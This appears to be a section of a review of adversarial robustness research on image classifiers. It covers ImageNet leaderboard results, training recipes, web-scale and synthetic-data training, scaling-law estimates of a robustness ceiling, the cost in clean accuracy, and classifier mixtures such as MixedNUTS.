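On ImageNet, RobustBench tests models on 5,000 validation images, so one percentage point equals 50 images. Croce and colleagues publish a table of the models that anyone can download. The table omits a few entries on the full leaderboard. Its records come first from the Robustness library, a software package by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, and then from groups led by Hadi Salman, Edoardo Debenedetti, Chang Liu and Xu, in that order.

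| Entry | Date | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness library | October 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| Liu and colleagues | February 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Xu and colleagues | December 2023 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

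Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and merges patches between stages, so the windows in later stages cover larger areas of the image. The main alternative, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network that updates the ResNet with ideas from transformers. Xu's group pretrained its Swin-L to fill in hidden parts of images, and the model beat Liu's Swin-L by six test images.

Training contributed at least as much to the gain as new architectures did. The same network, Swin-B, scores 38.30% in a 2022 entry and 56.16% in Liu's 2023 version. The 2022 version is no more robust than Salman's WideResNet.

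### A better training recipe

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) examines what makes a good training recipe on ImageNet. The experiments changed one thing at a time on several small networks, using a two-step attack during training.

One change was to the stem, the part of a network that first processes the pixels. A standard ViT cuts the image into 16 by 16 pixel patches in a single step, and a ConvNeXt uses 4 by 4 patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this single step with a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually and hardly changes the number of weights. In the ViT, the stem has four convolutional layers that each halve the height and width, so an image 224 pixels wide still ends up as a 14 by 14 grid. The ConvNeXt needs only two such layers.

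They also started adversarial training from an ordinary classifier already trained on ImageNet, instead of from random weights. This classifier is not robust, but starting from it made training more stable and allowed heavy augmentation, which combines CutMix, MixUp (blending two images and their labels), random distortions and erased patches. Earlier groups had found that heavy augmentation could make adversarial training collapse, and a ConvNeXt starting from random weights did fail with it. Finally, they trained for 300 epochs instead of 50.

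The table adds the training changes one after another and shows robust accuracy with the original patch stem and with the convolutional stem.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Pre-trained start | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
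| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The three training changes together added 11 to 14 points. Heavy augmentation helped the ConvNeXt immediately, but helped the ViT only once training was longer. The convolutional stem added 4.1 points to the finished ViT and less than one to the ConvNeXt. The stem had a much larger effect against types of attack not used in training. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2, it raised the finished ConvNeXt's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and the ViT's from 37.5% to 50.4%. Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

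Unlike on CIFAR-10, weight averaging had little or no effect, and Singh and colleagues saw no overfitting with longer training, whereas Rice's group had seen robust accuracy on ImageNet collapse. The gains did not depend much on a stronger training attack, since training with a one-step attack lowered the score of a ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs by only 1.1 points. Starting from a classifier pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K did not help further.

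Their larger ConvNeXt-B reached 56.28% after 250 epochs with a three-step attack. A slightly different version, trained with a two-step attack, rose from 56.1% to 57.3% just from enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels. This is surprising because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change. The extra detail apparently helped the classifier more than the extra pixels helped the attacker. But under the larger limit of 8/255, accuracy was 2.5 points lower at 320 pixels than at 224.

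### Transformers or convolutions

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models. Earlier comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks had reached opposite conclusions because they limited the size of the change to each image differently. The study therefore searched for the smallest change to each image that made the model misclassify it, and plotted accuracy against the size of the change instead of fixing one limit.

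On the leaderboard, Liu and colleagues' Swin transformers score only slightly higher than their ConvNeXts, which are modern convolutional networks. Swin-B reaches 56.16% against 55.82% for ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-L reaches 59.56% against 58.48% for ConvNeXt-L. Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that adversarial training works much better on transformers, and best on Swin. The advantage over older ResNets is larger, but training differed as well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that the robust ResNet-101 in its comparison was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD, while the ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with a newer optimiser and stronger augmentation.

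Other comparisons of similar-sized networks also suggest that attention is not essential. With Singh's full training recipe and the original stems, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T beat the ViT-S by 4.6 points. However, in *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust image models, a ViT-S/16 beat a ResNet50 by 4.30 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on unattacked images that differ from the training photographs. For ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 14.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 53.5% to 59.4% on drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the objects. One possible reason is that robust models rely more on overall shape and less on fine texture. To examine this, Liu and colleagues removed the finest detail from each image and measured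 how much detail the models needed to classify it correctly. Adversarially trained models needed less detail than ordinary ones.

### Training on web-scale data

The ImageNet models described so far were all trained adversarially on about 1.3 million images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from Zekai Wang's) used up to about a thousand times as many. To limit the computation this requires, its method, AdvXL, splits training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images, usually 112 pixels wide, and a single-step attack. The short second stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack.

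On a ViT-B/16, pre-training with small images took a quarter as much computation as pre-training with full-size images and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, the model scored only 39.3%.

Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore trains the image network to match each picture with its caption, which a fixed, pre-trained text network has turned into a vector. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is

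$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right)$$

Here hᴵᵢ is the vector for image i and hᵀᵢ is the vector for its caption, both scaled to length one. The learned constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. The attack changes the image to raise this loss, and training then adjusts the model to lower it. The model classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of the class names.

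The next table shows how robust accuracy, again measured under 20-step PGD, grew with larger networks and more data. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 are larger than ViT-B/16. ImageNet-21K has 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are web collections of 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed in first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
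| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

A larger network helped little without more data. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Which architecture did better also depended on the data. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, transformers overtook WideResNets only once they were trained on millions of generated images.

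The largest AdvXL model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and an accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above Liu's Swin-L. It took about 12 times as much computation to train as the Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues trained it only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also scored 70.4% under the ℓ2 limit of 2.

Training on generated images can apparently achieve similar results. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% on ImageNet, which they credited to larger networks and more generated images. They also had to deal with swings in the training loss that led to overfitting. In 2021, Gowal's group had gained less than one point from five million generated ImageNet images. Croce and colleagues' table of downloadable models includes neither Wu and Huang's result nor AdvXL, so its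 top score of 59.68% is well below the best published figures.

### Why ImageNet and CIFAR scores are not comparable

The best published scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are now within four points of each other, but they aren't directly comparable because the limit on perturbations is half as large on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B for the smaller limit, and its score fell from 56.1% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255.

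ImageNet is harder to classify than CIFAR-10 because it has 1,000 classes. Even without an attack, the undefended ResNet-50 on the ImageNet board classifies only 76.52% of images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the undefended CIFAR-10 model. An ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide also has 49 times as many values for the attacker to change as a CIFAR picture, but it shows the object in much more detail, which helps the model.

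Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments come close to a direct comparison. They trained the ConvNeXt-B further for the 8/255 limit, which raised its ImageNet score to 33.2%, and then adapted it to each CIFAR dataset under the same limit. It scored 34.24% on CIFAR-100 and 58.17% on CIFAR-10.

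## How far robust accuracy can rise, and what it costs in clean accuracy

More and better training images and larger networks have all raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but each gain has needed more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the current top model, tried to estimate how far robust accuracy can rise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data.

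They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Each network saw almost every image only once, so that each additional image was new. Their main formula can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

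Here L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. Only better images can lower the third. The fitted exponents are α = 0.24 for network size and β = 0.23 for the number of images, while ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16 set the effect of image quality. The other constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. Because ζ is negative, adding more images lowers the loss less when the images are poor.

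For a network like the record holder, with 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.75, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. About four fifths of the loss would therefore remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality.

The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that were not used to fit it. It fitted poorly when the worst images were included, so Bartoldson and colleagues built a second, more complex formula that covers all seven settings. The two formulas led to similar conclusions.

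### Smaller networks and more images

A step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of three forward passes through the network, while an adversarial step takes 27, of which 21 generate the adversarial image and six compute the loss and its gradient. A whole training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations.

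This compute requirement and the loss formula determine the best split between network size and number of training images for a given compute budget. As the budget rises, both should grow at about the same rate if the images are good. By that standard, Zekai Wang's record network from 2023 was too large for its compute budget and was trained on too few images.

To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with the same amount of computation. It has 79 million weights, compared with 267 million for Wang's WideResNet-70-16, so it could process more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.90 points more than Wang's model, with nearly the same clean accuracy (93.11% against 93.25%). Some of the gain may come from better images, because two of the three generators had a lower FID than Wang's.

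The record model, a WideResNet-94-16, used about seven times as much computation as the WideResNet-82-8 but scored only 2.12 points higher, at 73.71%. Another of the group's models, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

An earlier study was even less optimistic about computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, number of attack steps and length of training. Some runs used a million generated images and others none. They divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best from each, and fitted

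$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Their best model scored 60.14%. Taken at face value, the law implies that reaching Wang's 70.69% would take about ten million times as much computation. Wang's group got there with the largest of the same network sizes, five times as many epochs and better images.

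Debenedetti and colleagues' power law is too pessimistic because it leaves out image quality and covers no more than a million generated images. They found that more computation raised robust accuracy further when they added generated images. The law also doesn't give an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a power law of this kind keeps rising, eventually past 100%.

They also failed to reproduce DeepMind's reported 63.58% for one recipe, getting 59.92% even after checking the code, architecture and settings. This 3.66-point gap is larger than the usual gain from replacing a WideResNet-28-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, so small differences between groups' results may reflect details of the training code.

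### The predicted ceiling

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their own models:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited weights and images and an FID of zero, the loss falls to E = 0.48, which gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, so they predict that robustness levels off near 90%. With the best images they had, at an FID of 1.65, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84%.

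They estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record model, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

The estimate is very sensitive to small errors because the curve is almost flat near the ceiling. With the published constants, 10³⁰ operations give an accuracy of 88.7%, and aiming one point lower would cut the computation about 300-fold. The exact power of ten is therefore unreliable, but scale alone would be impractical even if the estimate were 300 times too high.

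The ceiling is also uncertain because it lies about 15 points above the best model the group trained. The second formula has a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. Both ceilings are for accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, where models score about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

Both laws also describe only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and transformers do better than the laws predict. For a WideResNet with as many weights as Wu's ViT-L/2, trained on 500 million images of the same quality, the main formula predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD. The ViT reached 74.97% under the stronger AutoAttack, although it had only 50 million different images and saw them repeatedly. This shows that the constants depend on the architecture, but it doesn't contradict a ceiling near 90%. Nobody has yet fitted such a law to transformers.

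### Attacked images that people get wrong

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the labeled object. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then did the same for the unattacked versions.

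The people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images. Some attacks blurred the object beyond recognition, while others gave it the features of another class. Even the weaker ten-step attack used in training made one horse look like something between a horse and a dog.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. They found 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

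People classified an average of about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. The researchers assumed that people would also get right all 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly, which gives the figure of about 90% (90.46%). GPT-4 got 44.12% of the difficult images right, for a total of 85.31% under the same assumption.

The attack targeted the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person, so the human score does not measure people's robust accuracy. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the images even before the attack. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling could therefore be partly a coincidence.

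The list of invalid images also depends on the model under attack. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that images made to attack a robust network fool people more easily, so the number of invalid images may grow as models improve. Because the list varies by model, the 79.49% cannot be compared with other models' scores on the leaderboard.

The study's results imply that most of the 20-point gap between the record model's clean and robust accuracy is a real weakness of the model. The model gets 632 images wrong without any attack, so the attack accounts for the other 1,997 errors. At most 727 of these are invalid, so there are at least 1,270 images, or 12.7 points, on which the model fails although the raters could still recognise the object.

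### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 models on four RobustBench boards with that of ordinary classifiers. One comparison uses the best ordinary model listed for each dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. Another uses an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one if no figure for the same architecture was available. The table shows how many points lower the robust models score on average.

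| Board | Robust models | Below best ordinary model | Ten most robust, below best | Below matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.01 | 5.85 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 5.70 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.47 | 21.21 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.88 | 13.06 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The averages over all models include many old entries, such as a five-layer network with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, so the column for the ten most robust models better shows how much clean accuracy current models give up for robustness. The best ordinary models have clean accuracies of 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

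Bunzel ranked the models by AutoAttack score, without the later corrections, and therefore named MeanSparse the most robust method on every board. Ranking by the corrected scores would change the average gap on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.85 to 5.98 points, because Wang's WideResNet-28-10 would replace the Neural ODE entry.

Matching architectures is a bigger problem, since 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For example, the WideResNet-70-16 is matched with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34%. On CIFAR-100, 10 of the 38 matches are exact, and keeping only those lowers the average gap by 3.5 points.

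Even exact matches do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The ordinary networks mostly come from original papers and standard code collections, whereas many of the robust ones trained on extra or generated images. Those images might also have raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy, in which case the comparison understates how much adversarial training lowers it. Carmon's 2019 experiments give a fairer comparison because they used the same external images in both cases. Clean accuracy was 96.4% without adversarial training and 89.69% with it.

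The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since shrunk. The record model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, only 1.10 points below RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 but 5.82 points below the best ordinary model.

### Combining two classifiers

One way to recover some of the lost accuracy is to run an ordinary and a robust network together. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the two networks' class probabilities without training either of them again. The combined score for class i is

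$$f_i(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)\big)$$

where h is the robust network's probability and g is 1 for the class chosen by the ordinary network and 0 for all others. The weight α is at least one half, so the robust network has more say. It is certain to prevail if its first choice leads its second by at least (1−α)/α.

Suppose α is 0.6 and an attack has made the ordinary network give "dog" a probability of 1 for a picture of a cat. If the robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the combined probabilities are 0.54 for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". If the robust network is unsure, with 0.50 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", the combined probabilities are 0.30 and 0.64, so the answer is "dog".

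The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On clean images, the more accurate ordinary network can therefore correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Under attack, the robust network's confidence is often high enough to outweigh the ordinary network's prediction.

MixedNUTS strengthens this pattern by transforming the robust network's logits. It puts them on a common scale, pushes the small ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which makes confident answers more confident and uncertain ones less confident. The transformation has three parameters. After a single round of attacks on a small set of images, a laptop can find good values for them in under ten seconds.

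On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues used Peng's robust network in a mixture, which raised clean accuracy from 93.27% to 95.19% and lowered robust accuracy from 71.07% to 69.71%. The 69.71% figure comes from an attack adapted to the mixture; RobustBench lists 70.08% under standard AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87 points. The mixture needs at least a quarter more computation per image than the robust network alone.

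Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same group, trains a third network to set the balance between the two classifiers. It has slightly higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.23%) but lower robust accuracy (68.06%). Both methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, but neither mixture is as robust as the robust network inside it.

### No entries after 2024

In April 2026, the main CIFAR-10 board on RobustBench had no entries dated after 2024. Bunzel reports that, as of July 2026, the newest RobustBench model was from 2024 and there were 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, the same number as in April. It is unclear from the dates alone whether researchers stopped submitting models or the maintainers stopped adding them.

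Researchers reported new best results in 2025 on both CIFAR-10 (Wu's transformers) and ImageNet. In June 2026, Kai Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported a still higher CIFAR-10 score, obtained by replacing the final layer of Bartoldson's network.

The usual final layer multiplies the image's features by a set of weights for each class. The replacement layer instead measures how far the features lie from a typical example of each class. Wang argues that this makes the prediction less sensitive to small changes. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

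This result needs more checking than Wu's. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the same batch and on the old layer's predictions, which can jump from one class to another after a tiny change. Wang acknowledges that this defeats standard gradient attacks and therefore attacked two substitute models and added Square Attack. This tests the method more carefully than AutoAttack alone, but MeanSparse and the Neural ODE also appeared to improve a strong network until someone found a better attack.
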